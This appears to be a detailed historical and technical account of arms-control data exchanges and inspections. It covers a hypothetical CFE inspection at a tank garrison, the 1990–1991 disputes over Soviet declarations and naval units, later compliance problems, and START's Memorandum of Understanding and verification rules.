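Suppose state A's list, valid on 1 January, has these entries for a declared site called Millbrook:

| Listed at Millbrook | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th Tank Regiment | 94 (62 T-72, 32 T-55) | 46 | 18 |
| 7th Repair Unit | 9 (all T-72) | 4 | 0 |
| Marked "export" | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In March the regiment receives six more T-72s. That is 6.4 percent of its tanks, so A does not have to notify anyone.

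At eight o'clock on a Monday morning in September, state B gives the minimum 36 hours' notice that nine inspectors will land at one of A's airports at eight on Tuesday evening. B names the airport but not the garrison. The team may name the site between one and 16 hours after landing, and it names Millbrook after ten, at six on Wednesday morning. A may then take up to six hours to prepare the site and must normally get the team there within nine, by three in the afternoon. Officers across the region have known since Monday that an inspection was coming, but Millbrook's commander has at most nine hours between learning that the site was chosen and the team's arrival. That is enough time to hide some surplus tanks in the woods, though a convoy of tanks is easy to notice.

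On arrival the inspectors receive a diagram of the site's perimeter, main buildings and each unit's areas. They have half an hour to choose an object of verification, and they choose the tank regiment. The commander then has up to an hour to brief them and must explain every difference between the last reported figures and what is there that day.

The list shows 94 tanks, and the garrison has 76. The commander explains that six T-72s arrived in March and that 24 tanks are away at a firing range, which he names. That accounts for the difference (94 + 6 − 24 = 76). If the garrison had held more tanks than the list showed, he would have had to say where the extra ones came from, when they arrived and how long they would stay.

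This briefing makes a loose notification rule workable. It also weakens the test, because A has supplied both the list and the explanation for departing from it. The test's value therefore depends on whether the explanation can be checked.

The inspectors split into three groups and start counting. They carry cameras, binoculars and tape measures, and they may enter any building where treaty-limited items are regularly present. They may also walk through the rest of the site, except the area that belongs only to the repair unit. The escorts may cover sensitive equipment with a shroud, but they have to say whether there is a tank underneath. They may also keep inspectors out of any room whose only entrances are personnel doors no more than two meters wide, and out of containers less than two meters in any dimension. Such doors are too narrow for a tank, but an AI accelerator would fit through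 them.

The team counts 44 T-72s and 32 T-55s, matching the briefing, and finds the 12 export tanks in a separate yard. The absent tanks make up about 26 percent of the regiment's listed total. Because this exceeds the treaty's 15 percent threshold, the team may go directly to the firing range, where it counts 24 T-72s.

So the numbers match, but without serial numbers on the list, B cannot be sure that the tanks at the range belong to this regiment. A could have borrowed them from another unit, or sent some of the tanks from Millbrook to the range ahead of the inspectors.

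Before leaving each site, the team leader hands over a written report with the times of arrival and departure and the number of items of each type that the team saw. The escorts may add comments and have an hour to countersign it. If the two sides disagree about a fact, the report records the disagreement, with the escorts' explanation and any photographs. Each government keeps a copy, and the treaty's Joint Consultative Group usually receives one too. On 15 December, A's new list should show 100 tanks for the regiment, and the six additional T-72s should either be gone from another unit's entry or be listed among the year's arrivals.

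### What the inspectors found

The parties began applying the treaty provisionally on 17 July 1992, some months before it formally took effect, and the baseline phase lasted until mid-November. If the number of objects of verification was still close to the February 1991 figure of 3,406, the 20 percent quota allowed about 680 visits in those 120 days, or nearly six a day.

Wallner, drawing on a German government report, reports 2,351 inspections between the treaty's entry into force and November 1995, but gives no separate figure for the baseline phase. The quotas for the whole period would have totaled roughly 1,700, so several hundred inspections must have been of other kinds, presumably mostly to watch the destruction of equipment.

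Wallner writes that, apart from isolated cases, these inspections revealed no serious difficulties or signs of violations, and that most of the declared information was confirmed on site. This is an encouraging judgment rather than an error rate. Outsiders would find it hard to calculate an error rate because the inspection protocol barred anyone from publishing a team's findings without the consent of the state that had sent it. A match also meant that the count agreed with the list after the commander had explained the differences. Fighting in the Caucasus kept inspectors out of some areas.

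The paperwork was less reliable. Some states missed the December deadline, left out required notifications or sent figures that contradicted each other. Wallner mostly blames overworked officials and the difficulty of getting information out of conflict zones, but he does not accept these explanations for Russia's figures on its northern and southern flanks, which other states disputed.

States of the former Eastern group received more than twice as many inspections as they carried out, and Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova carried out none. Every state had the right to inspect, but some lacked the money or trained staff to do so. NATO countries pooled their data in a shared database called VERITY, which held the annual lists, notifications and inspection reports. In 1994 they offered the Eastern states access, and all but Moldova accepted. NATO countries also invited guests from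 other countries on 1,247 of their 1,557 inspections, and 165 inspectors from Eastern states had joined them by November 1995.

Russia came to see the inspections as too intrusive, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and it stopped taking part in 2007. The other parties carried on. In March 2020 the US Air Force (2020) was still issuing instructions on CFE compliance to its units in Europe.

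## Disputes over CFE figures, 1990 to 2007

The first CFE data exchange began a dispute that held up the treaty for seven months. On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing in Paris, officials set out their countries' data books on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, and delegates went around collecting copies. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, remembered the "aura of a bazaar", according to a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists. Within days, US officials were telling President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet list was 20,000 to 40,000 items short. They thought it left out 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armored vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 combat aircraft.

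A few weeks later a separate dispute arose over several thousand Soviet weapons that were plainly still west of the Urals but that Moscow said the treaty did not limit. Satellites could help find missing tanks, but they could not show whether the treaty's limits applied to tanks that belonged to the navy.

### The missing weapons

Soviet holdings between the Atlantic and the Urals had fallen by more than half since the summer of 1988:

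| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 | Fall since July 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 | 20,886 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 | 28,572 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 | 28,452 |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 | 77,910 |

The history published by the Federation of American Scientists gives a total of 78,518 for August 1990, a fall of 27,452 in armored vehicles and an overall fall of 76,910. The figures shown here differ because they are calculated from the holdings the history lists for each category.

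Soviet diplomats explained that the army had been pulling out of Eastern Europe. They said that since 1989 it had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and had sent another 8,000, along with thousands of other weapons, to units in Asia or depots beyond the Urals. The treaty did not require the Soviet Union to list or destroy weapons east of the Urals.

The Soviet Union had disclosed the withdrawal before signing the treaty. General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, described much of it at a Pentagon press conference in early October. On 13 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, sent figures in a letter to James Baker, the US secretary of state. About 66,000 of the 78,000 weapons had gone by August 1990, so a careful reader of the letter should have expected most of the fall. American satellites had also provided evidence of the withdrawal.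 The day after the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that they had found many Soviet weapons rusting outdoors in Siberia.

American officials must therefore have already allowed for much of the withdrawal when they arrived at a gap of 20,000 to 40,000. In January 1991, new US intelligence estimates put the gap at probably 2,000 to 3,000.

In additional views printed with a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report (1991), a senator, evidently Jesse Helms, described how the analysts had reportedly worked. Most equipment west of the Urals was kept in sheds, so they had to estimate what some 900 units and installations held. They could count the weapons in the mostly open depots to the east, and each tank they found in the Siberian depots reduced the number they had to look for in Europe.

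Moscow gave a fuller account the following June in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). Between January 1989 and the signing, it had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, or 57,300 items in all. Subtracting these, and about 5,400 weapons in naval and rocket units that Moscow did not count, from the fall in reported holdings since 1988 leaves about 3,600 tanks, 2,500 artillery pieces and 9,100 armored vehicles. The remaining tanks roughly fit the Soviet claim about destruction, exports and conversion. The Soviet explanation is weakest for the armored vehicles, though some may have dropped out of the count because the treaty's definition of an armored combat vehicle was newer than the 1988 figure.

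Moving the weapons was legal because no treaty yet forbade it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, an adviser to the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the Americans that the army lacked bases in Europe for everything it was bringing home. But *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2020), Wilcox's study drawing on Soviet archives, reports that in December 1990 senior officials told Gorbachev the country needed a reserve of equipment beyond the Urals, because the treaty would leave NATO with an advantage of 1.4 to 1. Within two months, most of the same officials had approved instructions for the next foreign minister to assure Baker that Moscow intended no such reserve.

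The number of places open to inspection had fallen as well. In early October the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats to expect 1,600 objects of verification. The November list had 895, so the baseline quota of 20 percent would allow 179 inspections instead of 320. Soviet diplomats said that many support units had given up their equipment and no longer qualified. General Nikolai Chervov added that an earlier Soviet figure of 1,500 dated from 1988, before the negotiators had defined an object of verification. Chervov's explanation does not show why Grinevsky was still using a similar figure six weeks before the signing.

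The two governments worked through this problem site by site. By October 1991 the Americans were asking about 21 sites, and Moscow told its delegation to concede that eight of them should have been on the list. One was a repair plant at Kushchevskaya in southern Russia, where 700 armored vehicles were awaiting destruction.

### Tanks in the navy

The Soviet data books also showed that the General Staff had transferred three motor rifle divisions (infantry equipped with armored vehicles) to the naval infantry, the Soviet marines. It had created a new naval force for coastal defense. And it had assigned armored personnel carriers to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles. These forces held:

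| | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Both naval forces | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | – | 1,701 | – |

The history published by the Federation of American Scientists gives the rocket forces 1,791 carriers in one chapter and 1,701 in another. The lower number is almost certainly correct. It appears in the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which settled the dispute. It also fits the US government's count of "almost 5,500" disputed weapons, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. The 3,738 naval weapons, 1,701 carriers and 18 vehicles that had belonged to civil defense units add up to 5,457.

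Moscow argued that the treaty could not limit anything that belonged to the navy, because the negotiations had excluded naval forces. The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's former allies, pointed to Article III, the treaty's counting rule. It covers all equipment of the limited types in the treaty area except for a list of exemptions, which does not include ground weapons held by naval units.

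Their reading, that the treaty covered the navy's ground equipment, was much stronger. Dmitrii Yazov, the Soviet defense minister, partly conceded this in December 1990, when he told the US negotiator James Woolsey that he would have sought a written exemption for that equipment if he had been negotiating the treaty himself. The negotiators had written an exemption for naval aircraft but not for the navy's ground equipment.

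Washington worried about the precedent as much as the weapons. If Moscow could exempt one division from the limits by transferring it to the navy, it could do the same with others. Yazov worried about precedent too. In March 1991 he warned Gorbachev that if Moscow gave way, it might face limits on naval aircraft and lose its leverage for talks on naval forces, which it had long wanted and the United States had refused.

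### Seven months to a settlement

The United States, Germany, Britain and Canada took their questions to the Joint Consultative Group. The group was supposed to meet twice a year for four weeks at a time, but from late November 1990 it met almost continuously. The treaty allowed 90 days for corrections, which gave the Soviet Union a chance to revise its figures without admitting to a violation.

The Soviet Union made little use of this chance. When Woolsey flew to Moscow in early December, Yazov refused to discuss the naval units, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". At a meeting with Baker in Houston that month, Shevardnadze left the explanation to a general and, by Woolsey's account, sat through it stone-faced. Wilcox thinks Shevardnadze was hearing the claim for the first time. Shevardnadze resigned shortly afterwards.

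On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrections that added equipment belonging to DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security troops. This reduced its uncounted weapons from more than 6,000 to almost 5,500. It did not change its position on the naval and rocket forces. The same day, Baker announced that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate.

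Bush wrote to Gorbachev, and Baker appealed to the new foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, without much effect. In March, Baker told Bessmertnykh, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." In May, Gorbachev sent Moiseyev, the chief of the general staff, to Washington at the Americans' suggestion. The general staff had caused the problem, and Moiseyev, unlike the foreign ministry, could commit the army to a solution.

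Moiseyev brought terms that the Americans could accept, and the signatories adopted them at an extraordinary conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Soviet statement gives that place and date, and a Dutch treaty record on Overheid.nl (1992) confirms the date. The history published by the Federation of American Scientists instead places the conference in The Hague on 18 June.

Under the settlement, the Soviet Union could keep the disputed weapons in its naval units, up to the numbers it had declared, but had to offset them with cuts in its other forces. Its limit for tanks in the area was 13,150, so if the naval units held 933, its other forces could hold 12,217. To reach these levels, it had to remove 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces from the area, in addition to the reductions it was already required to make.

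It did not have to destroy all of them there. Half of the tanks and artillery pieces could go beyond the Urals if the army destroyed or converted an equal number on that side. Because half of 933 is 466.5, the lawyers had the two sides agree explicitly on 467. For 753 of the armored vehicles, the army only had to remove the seats from one side and weld in ammunition racks, which converted them into exempt look-alikes.

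The rocket forces' 1,701 carriers remained outside the treaty's limits but had their own ceiling. The United States accepted this partly because it wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be well guarded if the country became less stable.

The settlement did more to correct the count than to give inspectors access. Moscow had to report the naval units' equipment separately, in the same detail as its other equipment, but it kept the units off the list of objects of verification, so inspectors could visit them only through challenge inspections.

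Neither side had to give up its interpretation of Article III. According to the US commentary, the drafters invented the phrase "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories" to regulate the naval tanks without having to agree that the treaty limited them. The Soviet Union made its legally binding promises "outside the framework of the Treaty". It also accepted that all other land-based equipment in the area would count, whichever service held it, unless the treaty or its associated documents exempted it.

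The Senate Armed Services Committee complained that this approach left the Soviet Union at odds with 21 countries over a central rule, though it acknowledged that the final holdings would be the same as if Moscow had never made its claim. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany objected that Washington and Moscow had settled a dispute among 22 states by themselves. The other states could ask questions and record the result in the commission, but most of the bargaining took place elsewhere.

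The same day, the Soviet representative separately pledged that by the end of 1995 the Soviet Union would destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved there. It would not store the rest in sets ready for new divisions, and it would tell the other parties where the stored weapons were. The pledge was not legally binding and gave nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet Union only had to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm the destruction.

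Russia inherited the pledge and fell well behind. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the commission that the work cost too much and asked for three more years. He added that weather and neglect had made the weapons useless, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new Russian declaration with a deadline of 2000. Russia would display weathered vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could view them at their own expense before Russia scrapped them.

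### The Senate's objection

The June settlement did not establish how many weapons had been west of the Urals on 19 November 1990. That number mattered because the treaty required each state to destroy the difference between the holdings it had declared and those it was allowed to keep. A state that moved a tank out of the area without declaring it therefore had one fewer to destroy.

Based on the declared figures, the Soviet Union had to make 19,670 reductions, or about 23,400 including the additional naval ones. Helms argued in his additional views that it had failed to declare another 18,000 items and therefore had to make 37,670 reductions, not counting the naval ones. He called the Soviet list a fraud and said Moscow should not profit from it. Under the treaty, receiving a state's data did not mean accepting it, and Helms concluded that the baseline should come from American intelligence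 instead of the Soviet list.

There was some good evidence that the Soviet declaration was incomplete. The acting director of the CIA testified in July 1991 that some weapons being moved east had arrived a month or so after the treaty was signed, and that others Moscow claimed to have eliminated were still in the treaty area on the day of signing. Woolsey told the senators about roughly 800 undeclared aircraft and 800 undeclared ground items, plus a number "in the very low thousands" that the army had probably moved or destroyed too late. The Soviet Union had already added between 100 and 200 aircraft to its declaration after the Americans raised the matter in the commission.

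Helms put Woolsey's total at about 4,000, close to the January intelligence estimate and far below 18,000. The larger number seems to have included everything analysts thought should have been there, while the smaller one covered what they had good evidence for. Even in November 1991, three Republican senators noted that American intelligence agencies disagreed about the total.

Much of the uncertainty arose because the declarations counted equipment on a single date, 19 November 1990, in the middle of a large withdrawal. Tanks on a train just west of the Urals that day had to be declared, though the train might have left the treaty area by the next day. Inspectors could not settle such cases because they did not begin work until July 1992, long after the trains had arrived.

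The Senate Intelligence Committee offered the most careful reply to Helms. Its leaders agreed that the Soviet Union appeared to have improperly omitted many items, and wanted the government to keep pressing for an accurate account. But they attributed much of the ambiguity to the scale of the withdrawal. They thought American agencies would have tracked it better if the treaty's data exchange and inspections had already been in effect, a view that made the flawed first list a reason to bring the treaty into force.

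Most officials in the Bush administration wanted to calculate the reductions from the declared figures. Helms suspected they were simply avoiding a difficult negotiation. They probably were, but NATO's talks with the Warsaw Pact over troop numbers had shown how difficult that negotiation would be.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) made a blunter case for ratification. The Soviet Union would have to eliminate about 23,000 weapons, while the United States would not have to destroy any if it passed its surplus on to allies as planned. More than half of the equipment that American officials had once expected to see destroyed had left Europe, but the committee thought it would be "tragic folly" to dwell on this. This is a good argument for ratifying the treaty, but it does not answer the charge that the Soviet list was false.

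Eight Republicans on the Armed Services Committee proposed that the treaty not bind the United States until the matter was resolved. The Senate adopted a milder condition. It required the government to keep seeking clarification of what had been in the area on 19 November 1990, and to seek additional reductions if the president determined that any state had held more than it declared. The administration did not oppose the condition because it changed no figure and set no deadline.

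Helms voted for the treaty in committee, where it passed 19 to 0. He had suggested that the 14,500 weapons Moscow had promised to destroy beyond the Urals could roughly make up for the 18,000. The full Senate approved ratification on 25 November 1991 by 90 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 273*.

### Excess, unreported and unlisted weapons

A month later the Soviet Union dissolved. Eight of its successor states joined the treaty and divided the Soviet limits among themselves. Several of the longest-running disputes about their holdings arose from fighting in the Caucasus and Moldova, where governments did not control all of their territory.

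When the US Senate approved a 1996 revision of some of the treaty's regional limits, it required the president to certify each year which parties were complying. The US State Department's *Condition (5)(C) Report* (2011) shows where the old disputes stood at the end of 2010. Twenty-five of the 30 parties received certification; the exceptions were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

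Azerbaijan reported holdings above its own treaty limits. It exceeded them from 1995 to the start of 2000 and again from the start of 2007. Its list for 1 January 2010 showed more than 160 tanks over its limit of 220 and about 140 artillery pieces over its limit of 285. The government argued that it could not fully carry out the treaty while Armenian forces occupied part of its territory in the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both countries claimed.

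The data exchange worked in this case in that other states learned of the excess from Azerbaijan itself, but they had no way to make it eliminate the excess. The United States and its allies raised the violation in the commission and in bilateral talks for years. In October 2010 Belgium, speaking for the European Union in another security forum, expressed concern about arms exports to Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan replied that it had a right to prepare for its defense. It had taken some steps to reduce its excess, but in 2009 its artillery surplus grew by more than 20 pieces.

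Russia appears to have shipped treaty-limited equipment to Armenia between 1994 and 1996 without the required notifications, and Armenia appears not to have declared what it received. Under CFE, a transfer between two parties should appear in both countries' lists, so one careless or dishonest government is fairly easy to catch, but if both leave the transfer out, their lists still agree.

American and allied diplomats raised the shipments with Armenia, which did not change its position. They also raised long-standing compliance questions with Russia, which generally tried to deflect them and often responded with accusations of its own. Allied inspectors visited Armenian forces five times in 2010, but the annual list had no serial numbers, so they could not tell which tanks had arrived from Russia fifteen years earlier. The State Department doubted the matter could be resolved without a political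 settlement of the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict.

Some weapons did not appear in any country's declarations. The State Department called them "uncontrolled and unaccounted for equipment" and traced a large portion of the problem to Nagorno-Karabakh. Moldova had a similar problem in separatist-run Transnistria. By the end of 2001, Russia had removed or destroyed all the treaty-limited equipment it had declared in Moldova, but the separatists had other treaty-limited equipment that had been transferred to them.

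Nobody could declare the weapons that separatist authorities held. The authorities could not do so because they were not parties to the treaty and no party recognized them as states. The government that claimed the territory had no access to the weapons and might not know how many there were. A government that had supplied them could say they were no longer its own, as Moscow had said in 1990 about the missiles it had given East Germany. Because no state listed the units, they never became objects of verification, and a government that did not control an area could hardly escort inspectors through it.

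The commission could do little more than hear complaints. In October 2009 the Moldovan ambassador told its members that any Russian withdrawal should also deal with the equipment in separatist hands. The United States recorded the problem in its compliance reports but did not blame Moldova, which received its certification.

The State Department judged that none of these discrepancies was militarily significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole, though the Armenian and Azerbaijani ones might be significant to those two countries. In 1991, the Senate Intelligence Committee had warned that American intelligence would have trouble detecting small violations, and that a number of tanks too small to threaten NATO could still threaten a small neighbor.

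Russia and Ukraine had inherited the Soviet obligation, under the naval settlement, to offset the navy's weapons. In 2010 the State Department still listed Ukraine's share as unfulfilled.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on 12 December 2007. The United States did not consider Russia's reasons a legal justification. Russia sent no more annual lists or notifications, and by November 2010 it had refused 90 inspections. American diplomats stopped pursuing their older questions about Russian figures, including those about the shipments to Armenia, and concentrated on getting Russia to exchange data again.

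## START's Memorandum of Understanding and its six-monthly updates, 1991 to 2009

Russia and the United States exchanged lists of their long-range nuclear weapons every six months until 2009, even after Russia stopped sending CFE lists in 2007. The lists followed the format of the Memorandum of Understanding that the United States and the Soviet Union signed with START in July 1991. According to the US government's commentary, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the memorandum contained more data than the two sides had exchanged under the INF Treaty. It covered much of the infrastructure behind their nuclear forces, including facilities that inspectors had no right to visit.

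The negotiators could ask for this much detail because START covered only a couple of thousand missile launchers and bombers on each side, whereas the Soviet Union alone had listed more than 60,000 weapons under CFE. The smaller count made it practical to report every change in the figures.

### Four sections and ten annexes

The memorandum starts with counting values and totals and works down to individual bases:

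| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and throw-weight (the load a missile can deliver) attributed to each type of missile, and warheads attributed to bombers |
| Section II | Totals that count toward the treaty's main limits |
| Section III | Missiles that count as carrying fewer warheads than before, by base |
| Section IV | Other totals, such as test launchers and spare mobile missiles |
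| Annexes A, B and C | Land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, by base |
| Annexes D and E | Missiles at space launch sites; facilities no longer in use |
| Annexes F, G and H | Dimensions and other technical data |
| Annex I | Museum pieces, weapon names, airports for inspectors and other lists |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

START allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but inspectors could not open every missile to count them. Section I of the memorandum made the limit workable by listing a number of warheads for each existing type of missile. Under the counting rules in *START I*, the treaty text, every missile of that type counted as carrying that number. The Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine missile, had a value of three, reduced from seven, so a hundred launchers for it added 300 warheads to the Soviet total, regardless of how many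 were actually in them. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight, even if they could carry more. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons counted as one.

Similarly, START counted a deployed silo or submarine tube as containing a missile even when it was empty. This avoided arguments about what closed silos contained, but it made the totals larger than the forces in service. Under START's rules, Russia had 811 launchers and bombers with 3,906 warheads in mid-2009. An outside estimate that tried to exclude weapons no longer in use was 631 launchers and bombers with 2,822 warheads.

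The rules could also change a total when no weapon had moved. In January 2009 the United States listed 50 empty silos as Minuteman III missile silos. In July it listed them as silos for the Peacekeeper, which counted as more warheads, so the American warhead total rose.

### One base's entry

Teykovo, northeast of Moscow, was a base for missiles carried on trucks. The launchers at such a base normally stayed in garages inside small "restricted areas" and drove out into a much larger deployment area for exercises. Russia's update for 1 July 2009 listed these weapons there:

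| Restricted area | Deployed launchers | Deployed missiles | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teykovo-1 | 3 | 3 | SS-25 |
| Teykovo-2 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Teykovo-3 | 9 | 9 | Topol-M |
| Teykovo-4 | 6 | 6 | Topol-M |

The format for a base of this kind also had entries for the garages, the maintenance facility, support equipment, and any spare missiles and launchers. Coordinates gave the location of the base and each restricted area, and a series of points joined by straight lines marked the edge of the deployment area.

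Nine SS-25 launchers had left Teykovo-2, which was now empty, and outside observers guessed that Russia was clearing it for a new missile. The same update listed 49 Topol-M missiles in silos at another base, Tatishchevo, one fewer than in January. It also listed one spare silo-based Topol-M at the Votkinsk factory, where the missing missile had presumably gone for repair.

The memorandum used three marks to reduce the ambiguity of an empty cell, which can mean that a party has none of the item, that the question does not apply to it, or that a clerk forgot to fill it in. "NONE" meant that the party currently had no such item or facility, a claim that a single photograph could disprove. A dash meant that the entry did not apply to that party. A blank meant that the data did not exist yet, and that the party would supply it when it did.

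The U.S. State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements* called for most coordinates to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers, so a START entry was much less precise than a CFE entry, though a missile base is easier to find than a regiment's tank shed. If two places of the same type or appearance were less than a minute apart, the party had to add seconds. The other side could also ask for help telling two places apart, and it had to receive an answer within 15 days.

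Inspectors used the coordinates to find a facility and a site diagram to see where they could go within it. The diagram was drawn to scale and showed the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and every structure that was intended for declared items and large enough to hold them. It could omit structures whose entrances were too small for such items. With few exceptions, inspectors had the right to inspect everything inside the boundary.

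A party with something to hide therefore had a reason to redraw the boundary. Under Annex J, it could not on its own remove a building shown on the site diagram from an inspection site. It first had to tell the other side whether it would destroy, convert or keep the building, and the commission had to agree on the new boundary and on an inspection of the excluded part. In March 2000 the United States accepted a smaller diagram for Russia's Nenoksa missile test range, on the understanding that American inspectors could enter the removed land once.

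### Submarines that were somewhere else

The memorandum listed a submarine at its permanent base even when it was in a shipyard for a long overhaul. Listing the shipyard would have brought the yard under the treaty, and neither navy could have adequately protected the sensitive equipment there during an inspection. The negotiators accepted this arrangement because satellites could generally keep track of submarines.

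The entry for a submarine base counted the submarines assigned to it, whether or not they were in port. Inspectors could not compare that figure with the number in port, because the parties agreed in October 1994 that submarines in a base's waters were outside the inspection site. Inspectors checking the data could count spare missiles ashore, but their governments had to rely on satellites to count the submarines.

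The rule about home bases also let the United States avoid declaring a base abroad. Its missile submarines were operating from Holy Loch in Scotland, but it listed them at a facility in Charleston, South Carolina, because it did not regard its use of Holy Loch as basing. In letters exchanged when the treaty was signed, the United States said it would leave Holy Loch within five months of the treaty taking effect, and both signatories said they would not set up similar facilities.

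### Listed but not agreed

The governments signed the memorandum without accepting each other's figures. According to the US commentary, this let a government question a figure later without being told that it had already agreed to that figure.

The rule mattered because nobody had checked the 1990 figures on site, and baseline inspections did not begin until 1995. If the parties had agreed on the figures in 1991, inspectors who found a different number four years later would have been contradicting their own government.

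The exception was the initial warhead and throw-weight values for existing types of missile, which counted as agreed. For one Soviet missile, the SS-18, they could never change. The exception makes sense because these values are rules for counting, not factual claims like the number of missiles at a base. If either side could have reopened them at will, neither could have been sure whether it was under the limit of 6,000.

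START's negotiators avoided the kind of dispute that had stalled the Vienna talks by asking each government to vouch only for its own figures. The drawback was that figures never became final, but this did little harm because START's limits applied to what each side currently had.

### Keeping the list current

The main deadlines were in the *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty*:

| Event | When the other side had to hear |
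|---|---|
| The treaty takes effect | Full list within 30 days |
| A six-month period ends | Full list within 30 days |
| Most changes in the figures | Within 5 days |
| A spare missile moves between facilities | Within 48 hours of the end of the trip |
| Digging begins for a new silo | Within 5 days |
| A new facility is about to receive or send out missiles or bombers | At least 30 days ahead |
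| A newly declared factory is about to send out its first missile | At least 90 days ahead |
| Planned changes for the year | By 1 February |

The six-month periods began on 1 January 1995, so the updates gave figures for 1 January and 1 July. Each party had to repeat its whole list, even if little had changed. The commission later let parties replace six of the annexes with a statement that nothing in them had changed. They still had to send in full the three annexes that listed weapons by base.

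Old figures could be correct but misleading. The first memorandum listed 12 launchers for the Soviet SS-N-17 missile, all on one submarine. The Soviet Union had eliminated them before the treaty was signed, but the memorandum gave holdings as of 1 September 1990, when they still existed, so they stayed on the list until the first update.

A weapon can appear at a site nobody has declared, which is a weakness of any list by site. START addressed this by requiring a party to report a new missile store 30 days before the first missile arrived, so a missile at an undeclared store was a violation from the moment it got there. If parties had been allowed to report a store after filling it, a satellite photograph of missiles arriving could have meant either a violation or a report that had not yet come in.

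The protocol also covered transfers to allies, which the INF memorandum had omitted. A party that moved treaty items to or from another country under an existing arrangement had to report their number and type within 48 hours. The main such arrangement was the American supply of submarine-launched missiles to Britain.

The data exchange had one large gap. In a crisis, a party could scatter its mobile missiles and bombers to protect them from attack, and it could suspend notifications and inspections while they were away from their bases. The message formats in the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* show that after resuming its obligations, a party had to send a completely new list, along with the notifications it would otherwise have sent during the suspension.

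After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine each had to give the United States its own data. They could combine their totals in a single message, but each remained responsible for giving the others accurate and complete figures on time. The United States sent its notifications to all four.

### Identifiers for mobile missiles

Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, each party had to report the unique identifier of every missile built for mobile launchers, along with the missile's location or, if it was in transit, its destination. After that, every report of a transit, a relocation or another change in the data for a missile had to include the missile's identifier.

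Suppose Russia reports that missile 4417 has left Votkinsk for Teykovo. Two months later, American inspectors find a missile with that number at another base, although Russia has not reported a second move. Even if both bases hold the declared total of missiles, the records conflict, and Russia has to explain that particular missile. If the inspectors find a number that Russia has never reported, Russia may have left that missile off its first list.

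The parties limited this system of identifiers to mobile missiles because those were the easiest to hide or move. A missile in a silo had no identifier that the other side could follow. The Topol-M at Votkinsk in July 2009 was presumably the one missing from Tatishchevo, but no one could confirm this from the list. New START later required identifiers for every missile and bomber.

### How inspectors tested the figures

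Inspectors arriving for one of the 15 data update inspections allowed each year received a briefing and a copy of the site diagram marked with the locations of the declared items. The escorts had to update the diagram for the visit, so it had to show a shed built since the last version even if no deadline for reporting it had passed. They also had to say which of the site's missile-loading equipment was absent and why.

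Inspectors mostly identified a missile by measuring it and comparing its length and diameter with the technical annexes. The figures in the annexes also had to be checked, because a false length would have made a correct measurement look wrong. Before the treaty took effect, each side therefore exhibited its missiles and bombers for the other to measure. The parties also exchanged photographs of each type, taken beside a gauge with alternating black and white sections, usually half a meter long.

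Inspectors could not always tell missile types apart by measuring them. The United States stored Minuteman missiles in stages and counted each first stage as a missile, but the Minuteman II and Minuteman III had the same first stage. To help Russian inspectors, the Americans put a permanent label on each first stage, marked II or III. According to the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), inspectors could use the labels when comparing a count with the declared number. Such a label prevents honest confusion but proves little about the missile, because the inspected side put it there.

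Training missiles caused a similar problem, since they had to look like real ones. In the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, the parties specified visible damage for each model. A Minuteman used for training had a triangular notch at least ten centimeters high cut into one nozzle. Many other models had holes drilled through the casing or nozzle. Inspectors could use a hole in the rocket motor, unlike a label, to help judge whether a missile could fly.

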